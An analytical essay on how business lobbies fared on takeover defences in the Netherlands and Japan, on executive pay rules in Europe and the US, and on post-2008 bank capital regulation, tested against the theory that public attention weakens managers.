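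The Dutch case is better evidence of managers' power than the French sale of the hard cores, because Dutch managers had real opponents. The Liberal party, the VVD, was in government from 1994 to 2006. Culpepper (2010) reports in *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition* that the managers' lobby consistently defeated reforms that both the Liberals and the institutional investors' organisations supported.

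It is less certain how hard the investors fought. Peters himself partly blamed shareholders for the lack of accountability. In a survey of Dutch institutional investors cited by de Jong and colleagues, only 20% thought they were responsible for supervising a company's investment policy, and 33% for supervising its pay. Managers may have won partly because many investors, who had the most to gain from reform, didn't think supervising companies was their job.

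It is also unclear how quiet the politics was. Fleckner and Hopt (2013) refer to a "very public debate" about the defences in the first half of the 1990s. That debate may have been public only among investors, lawyers and financial journalists, without affecting many votes, but the description suggests that the defences attracted some attention.

### Managers and unions

The Netherlands is known for corporatism, in which unions and employers settle economic questions together. Schnyder argues that they also defended the takeover rules together. Dutch labour had helped build the post-war system and had gained strong works councils from it, so the Social Democrats had little reason to join shareholders in an attack on managers. Eurofound reported in 1998 that employers and unions had both been fairly supportive of takeover defences, and that works councils and unions had always sided with their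 own management against a bidder.

Culpepper rejects this explanation and argues that a well-organised managers' lobby decided the matter, not bargaining between unions and employers. The Peters Committee is evidence for his account, since unions had no seat on it and complained that its report almost completely neglected workers. Its successor wrote a stronger code, in force from 2004. The preamble to the Corporate Governance Committee's *The Dutch Corporate Governance Code* lists the exchange, investors' bodies, the VEUO, a directors' association and the main employers' federation as having requested it, but no union.

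But unions can have influence without a seat. Ministers knew that if they tried to abolish the defences, they would face opposition from managers and workers at once. Because both groups opposed abolition, the survival of the defences can't show whose opposition mattered more.

Dutch unions had long asked for employees to appoint some members of supervisory boards, as in Germany, while employers generally preferred the existing system. The unions got part of what they wanted only after accounting scandals at the retailer Ahold and at Shell. According to Schnyder, the 2004 reform gave works councils an almost binding right to propose up to a third of the supervisory board, and gave shareholders the right to elect the board.

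Managers therefore lost the boards that chose their own members but kept their takeover defences, which both Christian Democrats and Social Democrats wanted to preserve. For example, certificate holders could now vote in ordinary times, but a trust office could still stop them from voting during a hostile bid. The scandals had made people angry about false accounts and weak supervision, but had given politicians little reason to look at preference shares.

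### Unilever and Akzo Nobel

In February 2017 the American food company Kraft Heinz offered about $143 billion for Unilever, the Anglo-Dutch consumer goods group. Unilever refused to negotiate, and Kraft Heinz withdrew two days after the offer became public. On 9 March, six days before the general election in the Netherlands, the Dutch paint maker Akzo Nobel announced that it had rejected an approach from an American rival, PPG. The economics minister, Henk Kamp, said the takeover would not be in the national interest.

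Akzo Nobel turned down two more proposals, the last worth about €27 billion. A foundation close to the company held priority shares with the right to make binding nominations to its boards, so PPG could not install new managers just by buying the company's shares. The hedge fund Elliott and other shareholders tried to call a meeting to dismiss the chairman. At the end of May, a court in Amsterdam refused to order the meeting, and PPG dropped its takeover attempt on 1 June.

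Public attention probably helped the managers, because voters who noticed a foreign buyer threatening a well-known employer were likely to take the company's side. But attention may not have been decisive. The foundation's rights were much older than the election campaign, and Kraft Heinz withdrew without testing Unilever's defences.

The bids also led to a new law. The coalition that took office in October 2017 promised listed companies a statutory response period. It came into force on 1 May 2021, when few voters were probably still thinking about PPG's bid. When a hostile bidder appears, or shareholders try to replace directors, the board can suspend the shareholders' power to appoint and dismiss directors for up to 250 days. The suspension needs the supervisory board's approval, and shareholders with at least 3% of the capital can ask the court to end it. The voluntary code had already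 allowed 180 days. Employers' organisations had asked for legal protection, while Eumedion, which represents institutional investors, opposed the law.

### How Japan lost its patient owners

Japanese managers relied on each other for protection from takeovers, rather than on statutes as Dutch managers did. After the Second World War, most large Japanese companies belonged to groups centred on a bank, and group members held each other's shares. Armour, Jacobs and Milhaupt (2011), in *The Evolution of Hostile Takeover Regimes in Developed and Emerging Markets*, found that Japan had only two legal rules on takeovers before 2005. The first required a buyer who wanted a third or more of a company to buy on the market or make an offer to all shareholders. The second let managers place new shares with a friendly investor if their main purpose was to raise capital rather than to stay in control.

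Culpepper (2010), in *Managers, Bureaucrats, and Institutional Change in Japan*, dates the end of the protection that long-term shareholders had provided to between 1996 and 2005. Share prices had collapsed after 1990, and banks had to repair their balance sheets and meet international capital standards. Banks' share of the stock market fell from 15% in 1996 to less than 5% in 2007, while foreign investors' share rose from about 10% to about 27% over roughly the same period.

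Many Japanese banks sold their stakes because they needed the money, unlike the French companies that sold theirs to expand. The banks' sales are therefore little evidence of what managers wanted, and Culpepper's argument depends more on what managers did once the friendly shareholders had gone.

### Livedoor and the study group

In February 2005 Livedoor, an internet company run by the 32-year-old Masafumi Horie, bought about a third of Nippon Broadcasting System (NBS), a radio company. It bought most of the shares in off-hours trading, which the offer rule did not cover. NBS was fairly small, but it owned 22.5% of Fuji Television, one of Japan's main broadcasters, so whoever controlled NBS would also control a large stake in Fuji. Fuji owned only 12.4% of NBS. Armour and colleagues write that the bid transfixed the public and made hostile takeovers a subject of everyday conversation.

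NBS tried to issue warrants to Fuji, which could have used them to dilute Livedoor's stake drastically. On 23 March the Tokyo High Court blocked this because the board's main purpose was to keep control. The judges would allow defences against abusive bidders, such as those who plan to strip a company of its key technology or sell their shares back to it at a premium, but they found too little evidence that Livedoor was one.

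By then specialists had been working on new rules for months. In 2004 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Ministry of Justice had set up a study group of legal experts and business representatives. It published its report in March 2005, during the Livedoor battle, and the ministries issued guidelines in May. METI had no formal authority over company law, and because the guidelines were not binding, parliament did not have to vote on them.

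Under the guidelines, companies should use defences only to protect "corporate value", disclose them in advance, respect the reasonable will of shareholders and do no more than necessary. One member of the study group observed that "corporate value" could mean either the interests of shareholders or those of everyone involved in the company, including employees. This ambiguity could help a board justify refusing a high offer.

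Culpepper told a seminar in Tokyo in 2007 that business executives, with help from bureaucrats, had played a major role in framing the debate, according to The Japan Times. The membership and timing of the study group support this claim better than the content of the guidelines does. American boards can adopt a poison pill without asking their shareholders, and Japanese managers would presumably have liked the same freedom, but the guidelines encouraged them to seek shareholder approval.

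### A wave of defences

The usual Japanese takeover defence was little more than a press release in which the board announced the procedure that anyone who wanted a large stake, typically 20%, would have to follow. If a bidder appeared, a special committee would assess the bid and could recommend that the board issue warrants to every shareholder except the bidder. Hosono, Takizawa and Tsuru (2011), in *Managerial Entrenchment and Antitakeover Provisions in Japan*, counted 47 companies that adopted such defences in the financial year 2005, 149 in 2006, 237 in 2007 and 132 in 2008. The total of 565 was 14.8% of listed companies.

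An event study compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. Yanagawa (2008), in *Changing Japanese Corporate Governance*, describes an event study of 99 companies that adopted defences in 2005, under a broader definition that also included increases in the number of shares a company may issue. On average, their shares did significantly worse than expected on the day of the decision and the day after, and the fall was larger for companies with stronger defences. For 60 companies that adopted defences in 2006, the average effect was still negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

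Yanagawa suggests that investors may have reacted badly to new defences in 2005 because they took them as a sign that managers expected bad news, not because the defences themselves destroyed value. The companies that adopted defences that year went on to report worse earnings, too soon for the defences to have caused the decline. In 2006 the companies' earnings did not worsen significantly, and investors stopped reacting in this way.

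Hosono and colleagues studied which companies adopted takeover defences. Past profits and stock market valuation made no difference. Older companies and those with more cross-shareholdings were more likely to adopt them, while companies whose managers owned more of the shares were less likely to. The researchers conclude that managers adopted defences to protect themselves.

The result on cross-shareholdings also shows how the old informal protection helped managers obtain the new formal kind. Most companies put their defences to a shareholders' vote. The Pension Fund Association often voted against them, while banks and companies in the same business group voted for them. Managers who still had friendly shareholders could win formal protection most easily, although managers without them needed it more. This complicates the conclusion about managers' motives, because companies with many cross-shareholdings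 may just have found it easier to win the vote.

### Bulldog Sauce and the guidelines of 2023

In 2007 the American fund Steel Partners made a hostile bid for Bulldog Sauce, the maker of a popular condiment. The company gave its shareholders three warrants for each share they owned. Steel could not use its warrants and received cash for them, so its stake fell from about 10% to less than 3%. Shareholders approved the plan with more than 80% of the votes, and the Supreme Court upheld it. NBS had lost in court two years earlier after its board acted without shareholder approval.

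Aronson and Matsunaka (2024) write in *Designing a New Framework to Regulate Hostile Takeovers in a Changing Japan* that shareholders, the media and the public seemed united against hostile takeovers at the time. Takeovers and their regulation then changed little for nearly 15 years. As at Akzo Nobel, public attention did not threaten managers, because the public disliked the bidder.

Over those years the number of companies with defences fell, from 571 in 2008 to 387 in 2018 on one count that Aronson and Matsunaka cite. Friendly shareholders became rarer, and new codes encouraged institutional investors to be more demanding. In November 2022 METI set up another study group, which led to guidelines in August 2023 that boards should give sincere consideration to serious offers. According to CNA's *Japan says companies can rebuff unsolicited bids amid takeover risk concerns*, bidders made eight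 unsolicited offers in 2025, and half of them succeeded. The Taiwanese company Yageo bought Shibaura Electronics, while the Canadian retailer Couche-Tard gave up on Seven & i and complained that the Japanese company would not engage.

A METI study group made hostile bids easier, which is odd if managers control the rules on obscure subjects. One explanation is that managers no longer agreed about such bids. Companies such as the motor maker Nidec wanted to buy rivals, and METI wanted industries to consolidate. Foreign shareholders had also become too important for many boards to ignore.

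Policy then shifted back in favour of target companies. In February 2026 a METI official said a board could refuse even a high offer if it believed the present managers would do more for corporate value. He denied that the ministry wanted to encourage defences, but the government of Sanae Takaichi was worried about losing important technology to foreign buyers. In July METI issued three documents to explain the guidelines, according to *上場企業経営者が知っておくべき｢買収防衛策｣②*, a guide to takeover defences from the business magazine Toyo Keizai (東洋経済オンライン). The activist investor Tsuyoshi Maruki thought the takeover rules had "completely" gone backwards, 田島 (2026) reports in the same magazine, in *経産省の買収指針｢ポイント･Q&A｣で波紋*.

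Politicians had also begun to take part. In April the government blocked an acquisition by an Asian private equity fund on national security grounds. Mondaq's *Navigating Japan's Foreign Investment Rules* (2026) describes this as only the second officially confirmed block of this kind, after one in 2008. In July a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party warned of suspected collusion between activist investors and buyout funds, according to AsiaOne's *Japan's ruling party warns about suspected collusion* (2026).

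Another change more thoroughly closed the route that Livedoor had used. Soon after the battle, parliament extended the offer rule to off-hours trading, but buyers could still build a large stake through ordinary trading on the exchange. Kubodera (2026) explains in *Amendment Of Japan's Tender Offer Regulations* that since 1 May 2026, buyers must generally make a public offer if their purchases, including those on the exchange, would take them above 30%. The threshold used to be a third.

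### A famous bid and an obscure rule

The Livedoor case seems to count against the claim that public attention weakens business. Armour and colleagues call an issue salient when the media, and then voters, focus on it. They expect popular demands to then override the usual specialists, often against the interests of business. Livedoor dominated the Japanese media for weeks in 2005, but a study group of lawyers and business people still wrote the takeover guidelines.

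As with Mannesmann, however, millions of people could follow the battle without caring whether shareholders must approve a warrant plan. If 60% of voters follow the battle and one in fifty of them chooses a candidate because of the rule, that is 1.2% of the electorate, well below the 5% at which the legislator in the earlier example lost her lead.

Horie stood for parliament in Japan's general election of September 2005 and lost. The campaign was mainly about whether to privatise the post office.

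Public attention to an event can still affect a rule indirectly. Armour and colleagues find that courts, ministries and private bodies often write takeover rules to prevent legislation that important groups would dislike. Members of the Japanese study group may have accepted shareholder approval partly because a one-sided report in March 2005 would have caused an outcry. But the ministries had set up the group the year before, so the takeover battle was not the reason it existed.

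The distinction between event and rule can also be used to explain away evidence against the theory, unless researchers measure attention to the rule separately. They could check, for example, whether news reports of the bid mention who must approve a defence, or whether parties include the rule in their programmes. Without such a measure for 2005, the Livedoor case is compatible with Culpepper's theory but does little to confirm it.

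The Netherlands offers a closer comparison, because its coalition agreement of October 2017 made two promises that large companies wanted. One was the response period, and the other was to abolish the tax on dividends, at a cost of about €1.4 billion a year. Unilever and Shell, among others, had lobbied for the tax cut, but no party had put it in its election programme. The opposition attacked it for a year as a present to foreign shareholders, and polls showed that most voters opposed it. In October 2018 Unilever abandoned a plan to move its headquarters to Rotterdam, which had been one of the main arguments for the tax cut, and the government dropped the cut within days. The response period attracted far less attention and became law.

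## Executive pay, where the public did pay attention

The managers who got their way on takeovers have had less success in keeping lawmakers away from their pay. Culpepper compares the two issues because so much else stays the same. The same associations speak for the same managers, and they know as much about bonuses as about poison pills. In *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, Culpepper (2012) starts from his finding that parties seldom fight managers over takeover rules. If voters' inattention is the reason, parties should be more willing to challenge managers over pay, which the public does notice.

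People can have a view on executive pay without knowing any company law. *CEO Pay Redux* recounts that during the 2016 American presidential campaign, Hillary Clinton complained that chief executives made 300 times as much as a typical worker, and Donald Trump called their pay "disgraceful". *Public Forces and Private Politics in American Big Business* (2012) attributes the subject's prominence partly to heavy press coverage of lavish pay during corporate scandals and to the growing number of Americans who depend on the stock market for their pensions.

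Divisions among firms probably don't explain managers' defeats on pay. In his 2021 article, Culpepper lists opposition to pay regulation among the few causes that still unite business. He adds that simple, emotive messages can drown out the complex arguments business makes.

Researchers can measure attention through press coverage or polls, and Culpepper cites work on both. Epstein and Segal's *Measuring Issue Salience* used front-page newspaper stories about Supreme Court decisions to measure what seemed important at the time rather than in hindsight. But editors may care about things that voters don't. Pollsters often ask people to name the country's most important problem, and Wlezien has warned that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going. Executive pay probably ranks higher in press coverage than in these polls, where it competes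 with jobs and prices.

### Pay laws in Germany and France

German policy on executive pay can be compared closely with its policy on takeovers, because the same coalition of parties decided both. Gerhard Schröder's government gave up board neutrality in 2001 after large companies lobbied against it. On pay, it relied at first on a voluntary code, which recommended that companies publish what each management board member earned. Many companies did not, and those that paid their managers more were less likely to comply. In 2005 the coalition made publication compulsory, unless shareholders voted by a 75% majority to keep the figures private.

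A voluntary code had helped Dutch managers keep their takeover defences for years, but German managers who ignored a voluntary code on pay soon faced a law. The German government sided with managers in 2001 and overrode them in 2005, a shift that a change of party can't explain. In June 2009, three months before a federal election, the German parliament also provided for advisory shareholder votes on pay. According to the High Pay Centre's *Leading or lagging* (2020), Germany capped salaries at companies it had bailed out and gave supervisory boards, including their worker members, more power over pay. Every country in the think tank's comparison except Japan had done more than Britain.

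French law on executive pay changed in several steps, most of them after a scandal or during an election. A 2001 law made listed companies reveal what their executives earned, which gave newspapers regular stories about greedy bosses. Project Syndicate's *Is the boss overpaid* observes that attention usually faded once journalists moved on. But in June 2006, the board of the construction company Vinci forced out its chairman, Antoine Zacharias, over his pay. Nicolas Sarkozy then promised in his presidential campaign to outlaw large "golden parachutes", the payments executives receive when they leave. His 2007 law tied these payments to performance, but the law firm Proskauer noted that it did not cover some pension benefits or payments for agreeing not to work for a competitor.

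In 2013 the French employers' associations added an advisory shareholder vote on pay to their own code. In 2016 a majority of votes at Renault's annual meeting opposed the pay of its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, but the board confirmed it anyway. Glass Lewis' *A Look at France's Approach to Executive Remuneration Voting* attributes the stricter law that followed to the public outcry. The law, Sapin II, passed that December and gave shareholders two binding votes a year, one on future pay policy and one on the amounts for the past year. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) adds that legislators inserted these votes by amendment, without an impact assessment. The haste gave companies less opportunity than they would normally expect to comment on the law's technical effects.

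### Two votes in Switzerland

In Switzerland, anyone who collects 100,000 signatures can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote. The airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and the public learned how much its managers had earned while it was failing. Thomas Minder, who ran a small cosmetics company, launched an initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006. Parliament spent years debating it and drew up a milder counter-proposal, while business associations campaigned against the original.

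The initiative gave shareholders of listed companies a binding vote each year on the pay of directors and top managers. It also banned golden parachutes and payments for joining a company, with prison sentences of up to three years for breaches. On 3 March 2013, 67.9% of voters accepted it. Swissinfo's *Voters crack down on corporate pay packages* notes that only 19 of the 182 earlier initiatives put to a vote since 1891 had passed.

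Economiesuisse, the main business association, had run an expensive campaign. Its director, Pascal Gentinetta, blamed the defeat partly on weak support from the centre and right, and partly on news that the drug company Novartis had promised its departing chairman, Daniel Vasella, 72 million francs. Vasella gave up the money after the story broke. But Gentinetta also told a newspaper that support had stood at 80% at the start, as The Local's *Minder 'hit a nerve'* (2013) reports. The majority therefore existed before the Vasella affair, which may have increased it.

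Business associations also warned that companies would leave the country. MercoPress (2013) described this threat as weak because the European Union was moving in the same direction. A threat to leave draws on structural power, and it is less effective if the likely destinations are adopting similar rules.

Eight months later, Swiss voters considered a proposal from the youth wing of the Social Democrats that went much further. The "1:12" initiative would have barred anyone from earning more than twelve times as much as the lowest-paid employee in the same company. Supporters put the average ratio in 2011 at 43, according to DW's *Swiss voters reject salary cap*. A company with that ratio would have had to cut its highest salary by 72% or pay its lowest earners about three and a half times as much. All 26 cantons rejected the proposal.

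| | 3 March 2013 | 24 November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Binding shareholder votes, no golden parachutes | Highest salary at most 12 times the lowest |
| Main business associations | Against | Against |
| Government | Against | Against |
| Turnout | 45.4% | 53% |
| Yes vote | 67.9% | 34.7% |

Turnout was higher in November, so lack of attention can't explain the second result, although other proposals on the ballot may have drawn some of the voters. The yes vote fell from roughly 1.6 million in March to just under 1 million in November, while the number of eligible voters rose from about 5.1 million to 5.2 million. Hundreds of thousands of people who supported the first proposal therefore opposed the second or didn't vote.

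In Swissinfo's *No upper limit put on executive salaries*, the political scientist Claude Longchamp attributed the difference to the content of the proposals. Minder wanted owners to control what their companies paid, which people on the right could support as a defence of property. The cap would have given the state control over wages, so the vote split along left-right lines, and the left usually loses such votes in Switzerland. Older voters in particular did not support the cap.

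The cap could also have cost ordinary people money. Business associations argued that lower top salaries would reduce tax revenue and contributions to the state pension system. Many voters might lose if the highest earners paid in less, whereas few stood to lose anything if shareholders could veto a bonus. A poll in October had found the two sides level, which suggests that the campaign persuaded many people. It doesn't show whether they responded to business spending or to an argument they found convincing.

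The share of people who vote on the issue, *s* in the earlier example of the legislator's margin, was high on both occasions. The proportion of those voters who opposed the firms, *p*, was about 68% in March but 35% in November. Attention made business depend on voters' opinion, and most voters agreed with business on the second proposal.

A referendum also differs from the elections in Culpepper's account. Voters decide on the rule alone, so someone who cares only slightly counts as much as someone who cares a great deal. The two Swiss results are therefore better evidence about opinion than about salience. The seven years before the March vote are more relevant, because elected politicians had chances to adopt Minder's proposal themselves and preferred something milder.

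### Whether the rules lowered pay

Britain introduced a yearly advisory vote on executive pay at the end of 2002. In *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation*, Ferri and Maber (2009) found no change afterwards in the level or growth of chief executives' pay, but pay did become more sensitive to poor performance, especially at companies where many shareholders had voted against the pay report. The same happened at companies with unusually high pay even where few shareholders had objected, so some boards seem to have acted early to avoid a bad vote.

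In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, began requiring companies to disclose much more about executive pay. The following year Congress stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million of a top executive's pay from their taxable profits. It exempted pay that depended on performance, and companies granted more share options. Conyon (2014), in *Executive Compensation and Board Governance*, reports that the median pay of chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from $2.9 million in 1992 to about $9 million in 2011 after adjusting for inflation, or about 6% a year.

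American shareholders have held advisory votes on executive pay since 2011. Median pay for S&P 500 chief executives has risen since then, partly because of inflation, and was about $17 million in 2024, according to the Associated Press and the data firm Equilar.

Pay might have risen even faster without these rules, so the American figures alone can't show that the rules failed. But disclosure may also push pay up. Boards like to think their chief executive is better than average, and they can see the average in published figures. If every board sets pay 5% above last year's median, the median doubles in about 14 years, even though each board can defend its own decision.

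Directors seem to dislike losing a vote. Barry (2023), in *Shareholder Voice and Executive Compensation*, modelled American boards that favour high pay and estimated that they see a lost advisory vote as costing about 2% of the company's value. A board that fears losing can reduce the package, but it can also redesign it so that shareholders will accept it.

Shareholders have little reason to pursue the aims of angry voters. They want pay to encourage managers to make the company more valuable, and they may happily approve a huge sum that seems to do so. The proposals about pay that activists filed at 64 American companies between 1992 and 1995 mostly reflected popular anger about how much executives were paid, but the votes depended more on whether the pay gave managers good incentives.

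A binding vote has drawbacks even for shareholders. Wagner and Wenk (2024) studied how the share prices of Swiss companies reacted to the new rules and found signs of a trade-off. A vote on amounts lets shareholders refuse an excessive payment, but managers who fear that shareholders may refuse to pay them later have less reason to do work their contract does not specify.

The rules also left gaps. Novartis had promised Vasella 72 million francs for not working for competitors. The Swiss government's ordinance of 2014 banned severance pay but still allowed such payments, and parliament did not limit them until a company law reform that took effect in 2023. The French law of 2007 had left a similar gap.

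Managers have lost some freedom over the form of their pay and the conditions attached to it. According to *Executive remuneration* (2024), regulation has grown over the past decade, and standards that began in banking now substantially shape how other companies pay their executives. Managers have been more successful in protecting the amount they receive, which is what most of the public anger was about. Swiss voters rejected the proposal that would have limited the amount directly.

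Managers can also revisit the rules later. In May 2025 the SEC asked for comments on its pay disclosure requirements, and the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, responded. Few voters follow such consultations, even on executive pay, which both presidential candidates denounced in 2016.

### Other differences between pay and takeovers

Executive pay gets more public attention than takeovers and is also easier to understand, so in Gormley's grid it belongs closer to the hearing room than to the board room. A legislator may need a manager to explain how preference shares work, but can judge a payment of 72 million francs without help. Managers' expertise is also less persuasive when they use it to defend their own salaries.

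German and Dutch workers often shared their managers' interest in keeping bidders out, which made takeover defences safer for politicians to support. Workers had no comparable reason to defend their managers' bonuses. The German government's different decisions in 2001 and 2005 may therefore owe as much to unions as to voters.

Some of these differences may matter because they affect public attention. If people notice pay because it is simple and offends them, and politicians act because people have noticed, Culpepper's explanation still holds. But simplicity could also weaken managers directly by making legislators less dependent on their advice. Pay is both simpler and more prominent than takeovers, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of attention.

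The French case avoids part of this problem because the subject stays the same. Pay was no easier to understand in 2016 than in 2013, but after Ghosn's pay became a scandal, binding votes in law replaced the advisory vote in the employers' own code. Public attention was not the only pressure on the government. The French market regulator, the AMF, notes in *French and European "say on pay" regimes* that on 9 December 2016, the date of the French law, the European institutions agreed on a directive to introduce shareholder votes on pay across the Union. France would have needed some law on the subject anyway, but the directive let governments make the votes advisory, and France made them binding.

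## Bank rules after 2008 and the fading of attention

Bank capital rules allow a longer test of the theory than French pay law does, because public interest in banks rose steeply in 2008 and later fell, while the rules stayed as technical as before. A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested in it, including profits they have left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Capital requirements set the minimum a bank must have, usually as a percentage of its loans and other assets, weighted for risk.

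Bankers generally want a low minimum capital requirement. Suppose that a bank has assets of 100 and makes a profit of 1 a year. If its capital is 4, shareholders earn 25% a year, and if it is 8, they earn about half that. But with capital of 4, the bank fails if its assets lose more than 4% of their value, while with 8 it can survive a loss twice as large. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, two economists who want much higher requirements, argue that bankers exaggerate the cost because investors should accept a lower return from a safer bank.

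Few people outside banking followed this argument until 2008, when several large banks had too little capital to cover their losses. Governments then used taxpayers' money to deal with the consequences of low capital requirements. The American Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and the British government became the majority owner of the Royal Bank of Scotland.

In 2010 the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards, responded to the 2008 crisis with Basel III. It raised the minimum for the most strictly defined kind of capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, and added a 2.5% buffer that banks can run down only if they limit dividends and bonuses. Specialists wrote these standards, but their governments were under pressure to show that taxpayers would not have to pay again.

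### Two laws

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. It created a consumer protection bureau for finance, required regulators to supervise the largest banks more strictly, and barred banks from most trading on their own account, a ban known as the Volcker rule.

Senate Republicans had blocked debate on the bill that April. On 27 April senators questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and quoted an email in which one of them had called a product the bank was selling a "shitty deal". The next day the Republicans let the debate begin. Culpepper and Lee, in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, argue that the hearings gave journalists a clear story about how Goldman had made money during the crisis and made its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, the face of finance. Culpepper, Jung and Lee, in *Banklash*, argue that the resulting media storm ended the Republicans' resistance.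 The timing fits, but the two parties had also been negotiating over the bill, and blocking it was becoming riskier as the November elections approached.

The British government went further in changing how banks were organised. In 2010 it appointed a commission under the economist Sir John Vickers, which recommended that large banks put their retail business, including household deposits, into a separate company with its own capital. Losses in investment banking would then be less likely to endanger ordinary accounts. Parliament made the separation law in 2013, and the banks had until the start of 2019 to carry it out.

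The banks had strong arguments, and some could threaten to move their headquarters abroad. Scott James, a political scientist at King's College London, explains why they still did not stop the reform. According to Culpepper's summary of his findings, the large banks stopped defending their common interests once they saw that David Cameron's coalition would impose the separation. Each then concentrated on the problems created by its own structure, and ministers could play them off against one another. Lloyds, for example, had little investment banking to separate, while Barclays had a great deal.

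In this account, the banks divided after the government had committed to reform, which suggests that public anger first pushed the government to act. But banks with such different businesses might have split over any structural reform, even one that got little public attention.

The Vickers commission also wanted the largest banks to have capital of about 4% of their total assets, without weighting for risk, but ministers kept to the international figure of 3%. Voters could easily understand a separation between high-street banking and trading, but a difference of one percentage point in a capital ratio meant little to most of them, so only specialists were likely to notice that the banks had won on this point.

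### What news of a scandal does to opinion

The Goldman hearing raises the question of whether news coverage changes what people want from regulation, or only brings out anger they already feel. Culpepper and colleagues tested this in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. They surveyed panels totaling 27,673 people, about 4,600 per country, in three waves during 2020.

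The first wave recorded respondents' backgrounds and political attitudes. In the second, the researchers showed some of them reports of bank scandals, using language from real news articles, and measured support for financial regulation. Across the six countries combined, every kind of scandal report increased that support, although results varied by country. The third wave repeated the test with different scandals. The combined result was the same, and so were the results in four of the six countries.

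Culpepper (2021) reported in the summary of a talk on the project that articles moved opinion most consistently when they connected a scandal to political capture, meaning undue influence by banks over politicians. Anger accounted for at least part of the effect, according to the project's report on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds.

The researchers had expected that news could persuade people about financial regulation. In every country, at least 40% of respondents said they understood the important issues in banking only slightly well or not well at all. Parties also gave them little guidance. In Australia, where a series of scandals led to a public inquiry into the banks, Culpepper and Lee's *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal* found no significant relationship between the party people supported in 2018 and their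 views on regulating finance.

Reading an article supplied in a survey is quite different from following the news, where many people would skip the article or see another one the next day that defended the banks. The experiment also measures opinion, not salience. In the legislator example, the articles raise *p*, the opposition to the firms among people who vote on the issue, but may not change *s*, the share of the electorate that votes on it.

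Even a small change in *p* can matter if *s* is high enough. Suppose scandal coverage raises opposition to the banks from 60% to 65% among people who vote on the issue. For a legislator with a 2-point lead, the share of the electorate that would have to vote on the issue to cost her the seat falls from 10% to 6.7%.

Culpepper and Lee develop the argument in their book *Billionaire Backlash* (2026). In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, an interview with Grossmann (2026), they say that scandals can often mobilise the public and other interests against big business, even when parties agree on little else. According to a review in Prospect, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 was an important exception, because Americans never agreed on what had gone wrong, and Republicans and Democrats read the events differently. Culpepper and Lee believe the scandal could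 otherwise have led to stricter rules. Bank regulation may therefore be a favourable case for their theory, since fewer people have a party line on it to defend.

### From the law to the rules

When Congress passed Dodd-Frank, it left regulators to work out much of the detail. The law firm Davis Polk counted almost 400 rules that agencies had to write. An agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments, and then issues a final rule with reasons for its choices. This process can take years. Legislators can therefore claim credit on the day a law passes, before agencies have written the exemptions and definitions that determine what a bank may do.

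The Volcker rule shows how much regulators can decide when they write the detailed rules for a law. Congress allowed banks to buy securities to sell to customers and to make trades that offset the risks in their other business. Regulators therefore had to define the difference between a trade for a customer and a bet with the bank's own money, although the two can look identical when they are made.

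Kimberly Krawiec, an American legal scholar, counted who had contact with the agencies before they published their draft of the rule in October 2011. Financial firms, their associations and their law firms accounted for about 93% of the meetings, and public interest groups, unions, researchers and everyone else for about 7%. Regulators also received some 8,000 letters from the public, but the great majority were copies of a form letter. Officials could learn from these copies that some people felt strongly about getting a tough rule, but not how to tell a hedge from a bet.

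Meetings, like committee seats, are evidence only of access, but banks also had the trading data that officials needed. While the agencies were still writing the Volcker rule in 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades in London that it had first described as a hedge. The final rule, issued in December 2013, required banks to show more precisely which risks a hedge was meant to reduce. A new scandal could thus affect even a detailed definition, but no such scandal arose for most of the several hundred rules.

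Anthony Downs, an American economist, had described in 1972 why public attention rarely lasts through this kind of work. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. A problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event makes people aware of it, and they are confident that society can solve it.
3. They realise what a solution would cost, and that some people benefit from the present arrangements.
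4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem receives little attention apart from occasional revivals.

Downs was writing about the environment and did not think every problem went through the cycle. He thought it was most likely when a problem directly hurt only a minority and soon stopped being exciting. Thin bank capital fits this description fairly well in a year without bank failures. Downs also noted that institutions created during a period of public enthusiasm usually survive it. Dodd-Frank's consumer bureau and its yearly stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how large banks would cope with a deep recession, outlasted the public's interest.

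Congress weakened other parts of the law. In 2018, with votes from both parties, it raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023 after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. In a review of the failure, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, partly blamed the lighter regime that followed the 2018 law.

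The loosening of rules after a crisis does not by itself prove business power. Culpepper and colleagues cite the legal scholar Roberta Romano, who has argued that, as an iron law of American finance, legislators act quickly after a crisis and with too little information. If she is right, some later changes correct the legislators' mistakes.

### Banks that wanted attention

German banks sought an exception to new capital rules while the public was still interested in them. Basel III would raise a bank's required total capital, including its buffer, from 8% to 10.5% of risk-weighted assets. As the European Union turned the standard into law, the banks wanted loans to small and medium-sized companies to be exempt from the increase.

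According to Keller (2015), in *Forging a new Mittelstand compromise*, the banks first presented evidence privately to policymakers, without success. They then argued to a wider audience that stricter rules would reduce credit to small firms, which have a special place in German ideas about the economy. Morgan and Ibsen note that the banks persuaded other businesses and trade unions that they too had something to lose. Politicians seeking popularity could now support a concession to banks by presenting it as help for local employers.

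The law of 2013 multiplied the capital requirement for most small-business loans by 0.7619. The number looks arbitrary, but it is 8 divided by 10.5:

$$10.5\% \times 0.7619 = 8\%.$$

The discount cancelled the increase exactly. For a loan of €1 million with a risk weight of 75%, a bank would have needed €78,750 of capital under the new standard. With the discount it needed €60,000, the same as before.

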